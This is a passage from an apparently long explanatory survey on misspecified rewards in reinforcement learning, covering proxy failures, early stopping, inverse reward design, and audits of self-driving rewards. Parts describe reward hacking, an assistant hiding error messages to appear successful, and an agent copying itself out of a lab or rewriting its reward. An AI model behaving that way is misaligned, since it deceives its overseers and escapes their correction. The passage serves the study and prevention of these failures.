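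Having little data adds to the problem. Ten comparisons put at most ten constraints on 32 weights, so the weights can change in at least 22 independent directions without changing the model's predictions for those comparisons. The fitting procedure returns one of the many weight vectors that agree with the person's answers. That vector may predict the person's next choice well, but it is weak evidence of how much the person values any particular feature.

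Barreto and colleagues mention that a developer could add handwritten features for agreed measures such as safety or factuality. The weights on these features would be clearly labelled but could still mislead. If the learned features also pick up on factual accuracy, their weights will reflect part of a person's concern for it, and the weight labelled "factuality" will understate that concern. Sharing features across people can therefore make a reward easy to personalise but harder to inspect, unless someone checks what the learned features measure.

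## Experiments with missing or badly measured outcomes

Most of the experiments on reuse started from features that measured something relevant. A critic of the weighted sum can reply that finding such features is most of the work. The linear form makes the weights easy to discuss, but no choice of weights makes up for a bad decision about what to measure.

### Four faults in the rocket's reward

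The rocket example is simple enough to show four different faults. If we ignore lethal accelerations and assume that Armstrong's weights describe what the passengers really want (−1 per turn and −10 per uncomfortable acceleration), the gentle flight is best, with a score of −12.

If the designer leaves out an outcome and the reward counts only turns, there is only one weight to set. With a negative weight, the rocket reaches the station in nine turns, and with a positive weight, it stays in space forever. A weight of zero makes every flight equally good, so no weight makes the gentle flight the single best one.

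Copying an expert doesn't help either, since the agent can match the expert's outcomes by mixing fast flights with flights that never dock. In *Goal completion*, Armstrong considers giving the agent more data by having a "cosmic wind" randomise the rocket's position and velocity before the expert takes over. The agent then sees the expert in many more situations, but it can still match the expert's outcomes by mixing the same two kinds of flight.

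Armstrong suggests that the agent look for a new feature that best separates the expert's actions from its own. An obvious guess is "accelerates by +2". Penalising that feature makes the rocket speed up gently but still brake hard. Penalising "accelerates by −2" as well fixes the braking. This approach risks overfitting, because an agent can always construct a feature that records exactly where it differed from the expert. Armstrong therefore wants a short list of plausible candidates, and suggests that people review the agent's choice.

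A designer who measures discomfort can still give it the wrong weight. If each uncomfortable acceleration counts as 0.3 turns instead of ten, the rocket takes the nine-turn flight with five uncomfortable accelerations.

The measurement may also be a poor proxy for what the designer cares about. Suppose the accelerometer registers only forward accelerations. On the gentle, ten-turn, nine-turn and hard flights from the earlier tables, it counts 0, 2, 3 and 4 uncomfortable accelerations, while the passengers feel 0, 3, 5 and 8. Recalibrating the sensor would correct its counts for these four flights, but not for every flight the rocket could learn. A rocket trained on the sensor's readings can accelerate by +1 six times and then by 0, −1, −2, −2 and −1, which covers the 36 squares in eleven turns. The sensor counts no uncomfortable accelerations on this flight, although the passengers feel two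 hard jolts.

Finally, the features may be right but the judge may be unable to see one of the outcomes. A judge who sees only arrival times, and assumes that every flight was comfortable, prefers the nine-turn flight to the gentle one. An algorithm that fits weights to this preference uses the true outcome totals, (9, 5) and (12, 0), so it penalizes an uncomfortable acceleration less than 3/5 as much as a turn.

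| Fault | What the reward contains | Turns and uncomfortable accelerations | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Both outcomes, correctly weighted | (12, 0) | −12 |
| Outcome left out | Turns only | (9, 5 or more) | −59 or lower |
| Wrong weight | Discomfort at 0.3 of a turn | (9, 5) | −59 |
| Poor proxy | Turns and forward jolts only | (11, 2 or more) | −31 or lower |
| Outcome the judge can't see | Discomfort below 0.6 of a turn | (10, 3) or (9, 5) | −40 or −59 |

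Someone who reads the reward can object to a weight equal to 0.3 of a turn, whether a designer or an algorithm chose it. But the reward with the bad sensor gives uncomfortable accelerations a weight of −10, exactly as the passengers want, so reading it won't reveal the sensor's fault.

### Nine flawed rewards from 2022

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested such faults in four simulated environments: highway traffic, COVID restrictions in a city modelled on Austin, insulin dosing for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game *Riverraid*. They wrote nine flawed rewards, trained agents on them, and scored the agents using the reward they had defined as the true one. Their main experiment varied the size of the agent's neural network.

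They sorted the flaws into three kinds. Misweighting keeps the right outcomes but gives them the wrong importance. An ontological error measures the same concept in a different way, and a scope error measures it in only part of the relevant area.

| Kind of flaw | Example | Rewards tested | Rewards that led to a drop in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misweighting | Lane changes penalised too little | 4 | 1 |
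| Ontological | Average speed instead of commute time | 4 | 3 |
| Scope | Speed monitored only near a merge | 1 | 1 |

Bad measurements did more damage than bad weights here, which supports the critic. But nine cases are too few to estimate how often each kind of flaw does harm, and the researchers chose how severe each flaw was. The categories are also loose. One of the "ontological" rewards balances health against the economy but ignores the political consequences of restrictions, so its flaw is a missing outcome. Misweighting also did harm in *Riverraid* when Pan and colleagues trained an agent for longer instead of enlarging its network.

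The traffic example shows how a reasonable measurement fails. The true reward increases as commutes get shorter, while the proxy increases with average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge the cars they controlled onto the highway, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped those cars on the ramp. Highway traffic no longer had to slow down, so the average speed rose even though the passengers on the ramp made no progress.

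In four of the five harmful cases, the agent's behaviour changed abruptly at some network size. A developer extrapolating from smaller agents would have missed the change. Checking the correlation between the proxy and the true reward would not have reliably warned them either, since it was positive in most cases, even on the behaviour of trained agents. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. Every detector they report in the main results scored below 60% on at least one task, where guessing scores 50%.

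The agents were very small. In one traffic task, the trusted policy's network had a single hidden layer of four units. We can therefore infer little about current systems from the sizes at which behaviour changed, but the incentive to keep cars on the ramp doesn't depend on network size.

The insulin example raises a different problem, because the designers had to decide whose objective was the true one. Pan and colleagues chose that of a patient who is short of money. The proxy objective was to minimise health risk, and the true objective was to minimise expected cost, at $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin. One visit costs as much as about 4,200 units. The larger network's treatment was safer but more expensive, so it counted as a failure. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses money as the proxy and health risk as the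 true objective, so a treatment that fails one benchmark could pass the other.

### Why a proxy helps before it hurts

Training on a flawed reward, or proxy, often improves the true outcome at first. Karwowski and colleagues explain this with the polytope of visit frequencies. Training moves a policy roughly in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. Inside the polytope nothing blocks that direction, and if the proxy and the true reward are less than 90 degrees apart, the true reward rises too. At the boundary the policy has to follow the edge in whichever direction still raises the proxy, which may lower the true reward.

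In a simple example, there are two outcomes, x and y, both measured relative to the untrained policy, which is at (0, 0). The true reward is x + y, but the proxy is x alone. The constraints are 2x + y ≤ 2, y ≤ 2, x ≥ −1 and y ≥ −1. Training first moves the policy to (1, 0), which raises the true reward from 0 to 1. After that, each further unit of x lowers y by two units. Training ends at (1.5, −1), where the true reward is 0.5. The best policy is at (0, 2), where the true reward is 2.

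Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for when to stop. Let θ be the largest angle that the designer thinks possible between the proxy and the true reward. Training should stop when

(gain in proxy) / (distance moved) < sin θ × (length of the proxy vector)

Below this threshold, the direction of travel is so far from the proxy that at least one reward within θ of the proxy would fall. In the example θ is 45 degrees, so the threshold is 0.71. The proxy gains 1 per unit of distance on the way to (1, 0) and 0.45 after that, so training stops at (1, 0).

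The experiments tested the theory on random pairs of rewards in grids, trees and randomly generated processes, using proxies at various distances from the true reward. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. The stopping rule prevented every such fall but gave up 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. In the small example, it stops at half the best possible score.

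The rule also needs a reliable value for θ. A designer who has forgotten an outcome is likely to set θ too low, and early stopping may then give no protection. Karwowski and colleagues cite a 2020 result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell that, under certain assumptions, optimising a reward that omits relevant features can produce arbitrarily bad results.

#### Staying close to known behaviour

Other methods keep the agent close to a reference policy that already behaves acceptably. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) compares two ways of doing this. One penalises differences in the actions the policies choose, and the other penalises differences in how often they visit each state. The second penalty has a mathematical guarantee of improving the unknown true reward, and it led to better true performance in all the environments tested. The penalty on actions was hard to tune in some of them. This makes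 sense because a small change in actions can greatly change how often the agent visits each state.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) instead trains a policy to do well under the worst true reward that is correlated with the proxy, and includes a version for linear rewards. Training against the worst weights protects against misweighted outcomes, but not against an outcome that is missing from the features.

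Rewards learned from human comparisons can also contain something that nobody meant to include. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models this as a weighted sum of true quality q and a spurious feature s, such as a confident tone:

r = αq + (1 − α)s

Suppose α is 0.5. A plain answer with q = 0.9 and s = 0 gets a reward of 0.45, while a confident answer with q = 0.5 and s = 1 gets 0.75. A model that initially gives each answer half the time has an average quality of 0.7. Training it to give only the higher-scoring answer lowers this to 0.5. A designer who could see s as a separate feature could solve the problem by setting its weight to zero, but a learned reward usually produces only r.

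### Reading stated weights as evidence

An agent can treat the weights it receives as evidence about what the designer wanted instead of taking them literally, as Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) propose in *Inverse Reward Design*. In their example, a designer who has seen only grass and dirt rewards a robot for reaching a target quickly while staying off the grass. The robot later encounters lava, which the designer never penalised but also never had a reason to think about.

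Let ŵ be the weights that the designer wrote, and μ(ŵ) the expected outcomes they produce in the setting the designer had in mind. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that designers tend to write weights that work well in that setting:

P(ŵ | w) ∝ exp(β w·μ(ŵ))

Here w stands for the true weights, and β for how good the designer is at the job. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for every possible w:

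P(w | ŵ) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·μ(ŵ)) / Z(w)

Z(w) sums the same exponential over all the weights the designer could have written. If the design setting has no lava, the lava count is zero for every ŵ, so the weight on lava affects neither the exponential nor Z(w). The agent's uncertainty about lava stays exactly as it was before it read the reward.

The stated weights affect this calculation only through the behaviour they produce. Armstrong's penalty of 1000 for a lethal acceleration and a penalty of 2 both produce the gentle flight, so the agent would draw the same conclusion from either. This discards information, because a designer who writes 1000 probably chose such a large number for a reason.

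To act on its uncertainty, the agent samples many plausible weight vectors and plans for the worst of them. This requires a reference point for the features. If a programmer shifts the features so that they are all zero for one action, that action scores zero under any weights, and a cautious agent picks it unless the alternative scores above zero under every sampled vector. In preliminary tests, measuring features relative to their average in the design setting worked best.

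The main tests used a grid world called Lavaland. The design setting was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test setting replaced 5% of the squares with lava. In the harder versions, the agent had no lava feature and saw each square only as 50 noisy numbers, whose distribution depended on the terrain. It entered lava less often than an agent that took the reward literally. Both agents did worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target. The classifier was fairly likely to label at least one lava square "target", which hurt the literal agent. The other agent's inference relied on behaviour planned from those labels, which made the uncertainty about the raw numbers harder to work out.

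The method can therefore handle an outcome that the designer forgot, if the agent's observations contain some trace of it. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) makes the related point that the set of possible true rewards can differ from the set the designer chose from, but the set of possible true rewards still has to contain something close to the truth. If a rocket's features record only turns, inference cannot produce a weight on discomfort. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also note that a cautious robot avoids everything unfamiliar, so it would steer around a pot of gold as well as lava. They propose asking the designer in such cases, but they ran no studies with people.

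### When the designer is wrong about the environment

Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, study designers with false beliefs about how the environment works. In their example, an agent can press one of two switches, one leading to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one. The designer confuses the two and rewards pressing the wrong switch, so the agent ends up in the unsafe state. Any reward that made the agent press the correct switch would look wrong to the designer. Mechergui and Sreedharan conclude that there may be no single "true" reward for an agent to infer, so their agent infers which states the designer expects it to reach or avoid.

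The example depends on rewarding the press of a switch. If the designer gives +1 for arriving in the safe state, the agent presses whichever switch leads there, and the designer's mistake does no harm. This is a good argument for rewarding outcomes instead of methods. But rewarding outcomes doesn't help designers who leave out a bad outcome because they think it is impossible, a case Mechergui and Sreedharan also discuss.

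Their algorithm starts from the stated reward and a model of what the designer believes. It finds the states that no optimal policy would visit if those beliefs were true, since the designer may want the agent to avoid them. It also finds the states that every optimal policy would visit, since these may be goals. Then it looks for a policy that avoids the first set of states and visits the second in the real environment. If there isn't one, it queries the designer about the states that cause the conflict.

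The tests used five kinds of grid world and simulated designers who always answered correctly. The designers answered between 1.4 and 14.25 questions on average, depending on the grid, with the highest average on a grid of 121 squares. A simplified version of inverse reward design used no questions and violated between 0.9 and 6 expectations on average. The comparison is weak because the simplified version left out the Bayesian inference that the original method relies on. The algorithm must also be given the designer's false beliefs in advance, and an engineer who knew them could often just correct the designer.

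### When the judge misreads what happened

A person who compares an agent's runs may see only part of what it did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that installs software and can hide its error messages. When a package is missing from the log, the user may think the assistant never tried to install it. If the user prefers this to a visible failure, training on the user's comparisons rewards the assistant for hiding errors. If the user is suspicious, the assistant instead learns to produce long logs that prove its success but that the user doesn't want to read.

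Lang and colleagues prove that one of these two problems must occur whenever such training produces a policy that looks best to the user while the policy that is actually best looks worse, assuming that the same events always produce the same observations. They then tested a version of training that takes the user's beliefs into account. It found the best policy in three of four small test cases with simulated users, while ordinary training found it in none. They attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the user's answers were compatible with several different rewards.

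Their model gives the user a probability for every possible sequence of events, which no real person has. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, replace these probabilities with beliefs about features. If Φ(τ) is the true outcome total of a run and Φ̂(τ) is what the judge believes it to be, then

judge's score = w·Φ̂(τ), true score = w·Φ(τ)

Because the same weights appear in both equations, an algorithm can fit w to the believed outcomes and then apply it to the true ones. In the rocket example, the judge who saw only arrival times believed that the totals were (9, 0) and (12, 0), so the judge's preference for the faster flight gives no information about the weight of discomfort. The algorithm therefore no longer infers that discomfort matters little.

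This works only if the judge's beliefs vary enough. Lang and Forré describe a judge who reads four blocks of code and misses the security vulnerability in one of them. The believed vulnerability is then zero for all four blocks, so the scores don't constrain the weight on vulnerabilities, and the algorithm may even return a positive weight. Adding a fifth block with a vulnerability that the judge notices solves the problem.

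For example, suppose the judge gives the fifth block −9 and the block with the unnoticed vulnerability +1, and believes the two differ only in the vulnerability. The vulnerability's weight must then be −10, so the corrected score for the misjudged block is −9. An algorithm that ignored the judge's beliefs would receive two blocks with the same features but very different scores.

Lang and Forré's work is purely theoretical and assumes that the judge gives exact scores and, in its basic form, that the algorithm knows what the judge believes. Lang and Forré show that a richer set of features can replace the judge's own if a linear formula translates one into the other, and they suggest looking for such features inside large AI models. Nobody would then have to list the judge's concepts. But something would still have to detect the vulnerability that the judge missed, and a developer with a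 reliable detector could show the judge its results.

### Correct rewards and learned goals

Steven Byrnes argues in *Reward Function Design* that even a reward without any of these faults may not determine what a trained agent pursues. Many agents choose between plans using a learned value function, which estimates how much reward each plan will bring. Training brings these estimates close to the actual reward in situations the agent has experienced, but they may be badly wrong for a new kind of plan. Normally the agent tries the plan, receives the reward and corrects the estimate. If the plan was to copy itself out of the laboratory or rewrite its own reward function, the correction comes too late.

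Byrnes's clearest example is that many people avoid an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted, although their brain's reward system would respond strongly to it. Some people with an addiction take medication that blocks the reward. That is good for them, but an agent that treated its reward function the same way would alarm a programmer.

If Byrnes is right, reading the weights is less useful than it seems, because the agent acts on a learned value function rather than on the weights themselves. Agents that use successor features are a partial exception. They compute values as w·ψ, so the designer's weights still apply directly, although the forecasts in ψ can be wrong in unfamiliar situations.

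Byrnes also sees a dilemma in how long to train. Long training fits the agent's motivations so closely to the reward that the agent exploits every error in the reward. Stopping early avoids some of that, but the agent's motivations then depend on the order in which it happened to learn things. Byrnes considers simply stopping early too crude to work.

One reader of the post proposed getting around the problem with an agent that treats its reward as evidence of what is valuable, much as inverse reward design treats written weights. Such an agent would hesitate before irreversible actions, in case later evidence pointed to different values. Byrnes answered that a reward function is whatever fills a particular slot in the learning algorithm, and that how the trained agent treats it depends on the algorithm's details. A designer would therefore have to build this caution into the agent or train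 it in.

Another reader argued that a sufficiently risk-averse agent would accept payment for good work instead of rebelling, almost regardless of its goals. But the risk aversion would also have to come from training, and it could fail to carry over to new situations either way. The reader expects a little extra training data to prevent this, and accepts that the scheme needs empirical tests before anyone deploys it.

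Byrnes concedes that most algorithms will produce a reward-maximising agent if they have unlimited time and the agent completely explores a finite environment. A rocket with 10,000 states could come close to meeting those conditions, but an agent that invents new plans in the outside world could not.

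## Inspecting rewards: audits and formal tests

A written reward can be checked without a trained agent by describing a few possible runs, multiplying their outcome totals by the weights, and seeing whether the resulting ranking makes sense. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2022) did this in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* for rewards that researchers had used to train self-driving cars.

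"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" reviews 19 papers, including all those found at leading robotics or machine learning venues, and characterises ten of their rewards in full. For these ten, it compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. The comparison is possible for nine of the rewards (a collision appears to be impossible in the tenth task), and seven of those nine give the car that crashes a higher return.

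### The CARLA reward

One of the seven comes from the paper that introduced CARLA, an open simulator for city driving. Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017), in *CARLA*, trained an agent on a weighted sum of five features, which the audit gives as

r = 1·Δd + 0.05·Δv − 0.00002·Δc − 2·Δs − 2·Δo

Δd is progress along the shortest route in metres, and Δv is the change in speed in km/h. Δc is the change in collision damage on a scale from 0 to 1. Δs is the change in the share of the car that overlaps the sidewalk, and Δo is the same measure for the opposite lane.

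An earlier version of the audit, which Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) posted under the same title, shows the calculations. On a 1 km route, a car that reaches 60 km/h and then wrecks itself in the opposite lane at the halfway point gets 500 + 3 − 0.00002 − 2, or about 501. A parked car gets 0, and a successful drive gets 1,003. The 0.00002 penalty for wrecking the car equals the reward for 0.02 millimetres of progress.

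That conclusion depends on the unit of damage. Dosovitskiy and colleagues describe the simulator's collision reading as "cumulative impact", which sounds more like a physical quantity than a fraction between 0 and 1. They also suggest that a "large negative reward" could explain why their agent hit pedestrians less often than the other systems they tested, but a reading of at most 1 would give a penalty of at most 0.00002. If the reading can run into the millions, the same weight could produce a serious penalty, although the impact would have to exceed 25 million before the crash scored below staying parked.

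The weights on the sidewalk and the opposite lane are also easy to misread, because they apply to the change in overlap, not the overlap itself. With a sidewalk weight of −2, a car that moves fully onto the sidewalk loses 2 points and gets them back when it returns to the road. Without discounting, the car receives no net penalty from this feature, even if it drives half a kilometre on the sidewalk before returning.

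A collision ends the run, so the car loses the 500 points it would have earned on the rest of the route. An agent trained on this reward therefore still has an incentive to avoid crashes, even though the formula has no term for them. But if the agent can't avoid crashing when it drives, the reward gives it no incentive to stay parked.

### The same penalty in different rewards

The returns in this table come from the 2021 version of the audit, except that the crash in the crowd task is recalculated here:

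| Task | Collision penalty | Crash halfway | Parked | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City driving, the CARLA reward | 0.00002 | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| City driving, another team's reward | 100 | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Roundabout | 10 | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Intersection | 10 | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a crowd | about 2,326 | about −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 |

The roundabout and intersection rewards have the same collision penalty, but only the intersection reward ranks crashing below staying parked. At the roundabout, the car earns up to 5 points for its speed every tenth of a second, so a fifth of a second of good driving offsets the collision penalty. At the intersection, the car earns nothing until it arrives.

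All seven reward functions that failed the test give the car positive reward at each step for ordinary driving, such as keeping up its speed or its distance from other cars. The two that passed penalize time instead. Unlike the other six that failed, one was written for a racing video game, and Knox and colleagues say it shouldn't have to meet the safety standards of real roads.

### How much risk a reward accepts

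Checking that a reward ranks a crash below staying parked is an easy test to pass. A more demanding test is how likely a crash has to be before the reward favours leaving the car parked. Knox gives the example of a reward that returns 10 for a successful drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. The outcomes are in the right order, but a car that succeeds nine times out of ten and otherwise crashes averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so this reward favours sending it out over leaving it parked.

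The indifference point is the probability of success p at which the two options are equally good:

10p − 50(1 − p) = 0, so p = 5/6

The reward favours driving when the probability of success is above 5/6. To tolerate at most one crash in a million drives, the designer would have to lower the return for a crash from −50 to about −10 million.

Probabilities per drive are hard to compare when one drive is 20 metres long and another is a kilometre, so Knox and colleagues convert them into distances. At the indifference point, the car completes p/(1 − p) drives for each crash, and the drive that ends in the crash adds half a route:

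km per collision = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × route length in km

For the intersection, p is 0.835 and the route is about 20 metres, which gives one collision every 0.11 km. For the crowd, p is 0.962 and the route is 40 metres, which gives one every 1.02 km. (The 2021 version prints the crowd task's crash return as −515.71, but its formula gives about −2,342, and only this figure leads to 1.02 km.)

For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated the collision rate of a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver in the US. They took the rate of police-reported collisions for that age group and multiplied it by 37 to account for drunkenness, which gives roughly one collision every 2,000 km. The crowd reward is the stricter of the two, yet it would favour driving even for a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager. The intersection reward would need a collision penalty of about 180,000, instead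 of 10, to favour driving only when the car crashes less often than the teenager.

#### How far the figures depend on assumptions

Knox and colleagues had to assume route lengths, speeds and how long a parked car waits, and they expect other reasonable choices to lead to the same conclusions. This is true for the intersection, where the indifference point remains far too lenient when the parked car's score changes. The parked car scores −1 because it waits for 20 seconds. Some of the paper's scenarios last 60 seconds, and waiting that long lowers the score to −3 and the indifference point to about 0.05 km per collision. Scoring the parked car at 0 raises the indifference point to about 0.26 km.

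The audit's result for the crowd task is less robust. The task's reward consists only of penalties, so even a perfect drive has a negative return. The audit gives the parked car −120 by assuming that it waits for two minutes, although running out of time isn't really an ending in that task. For a highway task, the audit instead assumes that a car can stay parked and score 0. If the crowd task worked the same way, its reward would be too harsh rather than too lenient, because it would rank staying parked above every drive, including the perfect one.

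#### Large penalties and clipping

One practical argument for small collision penalties is that an agent just starting to learn crashes often, so a realistic penalty may teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues answer that engineers can start from a policy that already drives fairly well, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value during training. Both approaches keep the true reward separate from whatever helps the agent learn, but the audit doesn't test either.

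A large penalty can also shrink during training. Some learning algorithms clip rewards, limiting each one to a fixed range. Knox warns about this using the example of a reward of −1,000,000 for a collision and +1 for arriving. If the algorithm clips rewards to between −1 and 1, the collision penalty is only as large as the reward for arriving. If a parked car gets 0, the indifference point drops from 0.999999 to 1/2. The written reward doesn't show this change, so an inspector also has to check the training code.

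### Why weights are hard to read

#### Scale

A weight shows how much one unit of a feature counts, but not how many units a typical run contains. *Interpretable End-to-end Urban Autonomous Driving with Latent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses a driving reward with a weight of 200 on collisions and 1 on speed in metres per second. At the target speed of 8 metres per second, the speed reward offsets the penalty for a collision in about 25 steps.

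The same reward puts a weight of 5 on the square of the steering angle and a weight of 0.2 on sideways acceleration, which is the steering angle times the square of the speed. At a steering angle of 0.1 and a speed of 8, the first term subtracts 0.05 points and the second subtracts 1.28, so the term with the smaller weight gives the larger penalty. Multiplying each weight by the amount its feature usually varies gives a much better idea of what matters.

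Some features are events and others last for many steps. The second city-driving reward in the table subtracts 100 points for hitting a vehicle or pedestrian, and the same amount for overlapping the sidewalk or the opposite lane. The overlap penalty applies at every step, ten times a second, so a car that spends one second in the opposite lane loses 1,000 points, as much as for ten collisions.

A reader can make this correction only if the paper gives the length of a step. Of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied in full, only one thoroughly described its reward, discount, step length and the conditions that end a run. The team got the missing details for the other nine by writing to the researchers.

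Knox and colleagues suggest avoiding the problem by measuring every outcome in money, so that the designer can add the outcomes up without weights. Some of the necessary prices already exist. In 2020, for example, the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $11.6 million when comparing small changes in risk. Setting the prices still requires difficult judgements, such as how much it is worth to spare a passenger a moment of fear.

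#### Overlap

When two features measure the same thing, neither weight shows its full importance. Knox and colleagues give the example of a reward that penalises both collisions and repair costs. Suppose the weights are −10 per collision and −1 per unit of repair cost, and that an average collision causes 4 units of damage to the car. Then

−10 × collisions − 1 × (4 × collisions + wear) = −14 × collisions − 1 × wear

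The real penalty for an average collision is 14, although the reward appears to set it at 10. A designer who later drops repair costs to simplify the reward also lowers the penalty for collisions, probably without meaning to. Knox and colleagues recommend splitting the features so that each harm appears once, for instance into injuries, damage to other people's property and repairs to the car. Shi and Knox also list redundancy as a recurring failure of reward design.

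#### Shaping that nobody mentions

Knox and colleagues judged that 13 of the 19 papers included reward shaping in their rewards. Two more were arguable, and four had none. The shaping terms encouraged cars to stay in the middle of the lane, steer straight, overtake or avoid changing lanes. This is usually good driving, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian.

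The audit studied ten papers in full, including eight of the 13. None of the eight separated the shaping from the true objective or discussed whether the shaping was safe, and only two acknowledged using it. One of these, the racing game paper, reported that its cars were slower than they could be partly because the reward led them to always aim for the centre of the track.

The intersection and crowd papers, the other two studied in full, contain no shaping, and only their rewards passed the crash test. The sample is small and the classification involves judgement, but shaping could plausibly cause failures because rewards for good habits add up over a long drive until they exceed the penalty for a crash.

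The audited papers date from 2017 to 2020. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) finds that distance from the lane centre is still among the most common terms in rewards for CARLA, along with speed and collisions. It doesn't repeat the crash test, so it can't show whether the weights have improved.

#### Names that promise too much

A feature with a clear name can still measure something odd. Knox and colleagues discuss "progress to the destination", defined as the share of the route that the car completes. A taxi that always drops its passengers halfway averages 0.5, and so does a taxi that completes half of its trips and cancels the rest before setting out. No weight on this feature can distinguish the two services, although most people would much prefer the one that cancels.

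Learned features, like those in the personal reward models described earlier, may have no names at all.

### Testing another agent's reward

An inspector who has a trusted reward can use it to test an agent someone else built. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) compares this to a driving test, in which a few well-chosen questions decide whether the agent passes. The paper defines an agent as aligned with a human if every policy optimal under the agent's reward is also optimal under the human's.

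Their exact test assumes that both rewards are weighted sums of the same known features, and that the robot always acts optimally for its own reward. The tester starts by computing the human's best policy and its successor features ψ. In every state s, the tester then compares each action a that is optimal for the human with each action b that isn't. If w′ stands for the robot's weights, the robot passes when every such comparison satisfies

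w′·(ψ(s, a) − ψ(s, b)) > 0

Each inequality restricts w′ to a half-space, as a preference comparison does. If w′ satisfies all of them, no single departure from the human's best policy improves the robot's return, so that policy is optimal for the robot too. Because the inequalities are strict, every action that is suboptimal for the human is also worse for the robot, and none of the robot's optimal policies uses it. If equality were allowed, a robot with weights of zero would pass the test even though every policy is optimal for it.

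Most of the inequalities are usually redundant. The tester can go through them one at a time, using a linear program to check whether the remaining ones imply it and dropping it if they do, until only the necessary ones are left. The tester does this once and can then reuse the shorter test on any robot without working out how that robot would behave.

#### Two questions for a rocket

Suppose the passengers hold Armstrong's weights, and consider only non-lethal flights from the usual starting point. A tester can certify another rocket with two questions. Does it rank the gentle flight above an equally comfortable flight that takes 13 turns? And does it rank the gentle flight above the ten-turn flight with three uncomfortable accelerations? If both answers are yes, then

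−w₁′ > 0 and 2w₁′ − 3w₂′ > 0

Together these imply that the gentle flight beats every other non-lethal flight, so further questions would add nothing.

A rocket whose reward function weights an uncomfortable acceleration as 0.7 of a turn passes this test, although the passengers would weight it as ten turns. The test certifies the rocket's behavior in this environment, not its weights. If engineers add a booster that saves five turns but causes one uncomfortable acceleration, the rocket will use it even though the passengers would prefer the slower trip.

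The exact test can also fail an aligned robot. When two actions tie for best under the human's reward, the test requires the robot to rank both above every wrong action. A robot that ranks only one of them above the wrong actions fails, even though it always takes that action and so behaves perfectly.

#### What the tester can ask

If the robot can report its weights, the tester needs to ask only one question. If it can only report its reward in particular states, the tester can solve for the weights using at most as many answers as there are features. The tester can also use the robot's preferences between trajectories, as in the rocket example.

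Watching a robot act can't establish with certainty that it chooses correctly. A robot that picks at random between a right and a wrong action will pass ten checks in a row about once in a thousand attempts, and it could pass any finite number of checks by luck. Brown and colleagues therefore tried several shortcuts for choosing the states in which to check a robot's actions.

In a small grid world with a goal worth 50, a penalty of 1 per ordinary square and a penalty of 50 per square of water, an exact test needed only two preference questions. One checked that the robot would rather reach the goal than wander, and the other that it would rather cross ordinary squares than water. In larger sets of random grids, the exact tests made no mistakes, as the theory guarantees. A shortcut that checked actions along a few informative trajectories was nearly perfect. Another shortcut, which checked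 only the states behind the necessary inequalities, needed fewer questions but passed more misaligned robots. Checking every state where the choice of action matters a lot took many more questions, and their number grew with the size of the grid even when the reward stayed equally simple.

#### Tests for people who can't write down their reward

The exact test requires weights that most people can't supply. Brown and colleagues instead collect people's preferences between trajectories and build the test from some of those comparisons. They drop near-ties, because a robot with slightly different weights could reasonably rank the two trajectories differently.

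They tried this in a driving simulator with simulated people whose preferences followed a hidden weighted sum. The best tests classified every reward correctly, and one of them needed only six of the 100 questions the simulated person had answered. Collecting more than 50 answers barely improved accuracy. But a reward counted as aligned if it agreed with the hidden reward on a large pool of similar questions, so the experiment measured agreement about trajectories, not how well a car would drive.

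A pilot study with real preferences reached 72% accuracy at best, on a set of rewards chosen so that roughly half were aligned. The researchers used their own preferences. They decided whether each reward was truly aligned by judging whether one optimal trajectory for it seemed reasonable, a procedure they call unjustified. The pilot is therefore weak evidence that the method works for ordinary users.

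#### One test for many environments

Brown and colleagues also prove that testing a robot in two specially built environments can certify it, to within a chosen error, for every environment with the same states and the same human reward. In each state of the two test environments, the robot can either stay there or take a gamble that leads to the best state with probability α and to the worst state otherwise. In one environment, α is slightly below the human's indifference point, the probability at which the human would value staying and gambling equally. In the other, it is slightly above.

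With returns of 10, 0 and −50 as before, the indifference point for being parked is 5/6, or 83.3%. The tester might offer the robot two gambles, one with an 82.3% chance of success and one with 84.3%. A robot that declines the worse gamble and takes the better one must value being parked almost exactly as the human does. Doing this for every state determines the whole reward, even if it isn't a weighted sum of known features.

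This counts as two questions in the theorem, but each requires the robot's choice in every state. For the rocket, that means about 20,000 choices. The tester also needs complete control over what happens after each action, which is realistic only in a simulator.

Brown and colleagues regard the shared features as their biggest assumption, but they note that the features can be complicated functions that a neural network has learned, and that some robots can detect when their features don't explain what a person wants and ask for help. Their test compares whole outcomes instead of individual weights, so differences in scale and overlapping features don't distort its results. But it checks agreement with the human's reward, so it can't catch mistakes in that reward. If the audit has the units right, the CARLA reward scores crashing halfway higher than staying parked, and a car could still pass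 a perfect test built from it.

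## Studies of people who write and tune rewards

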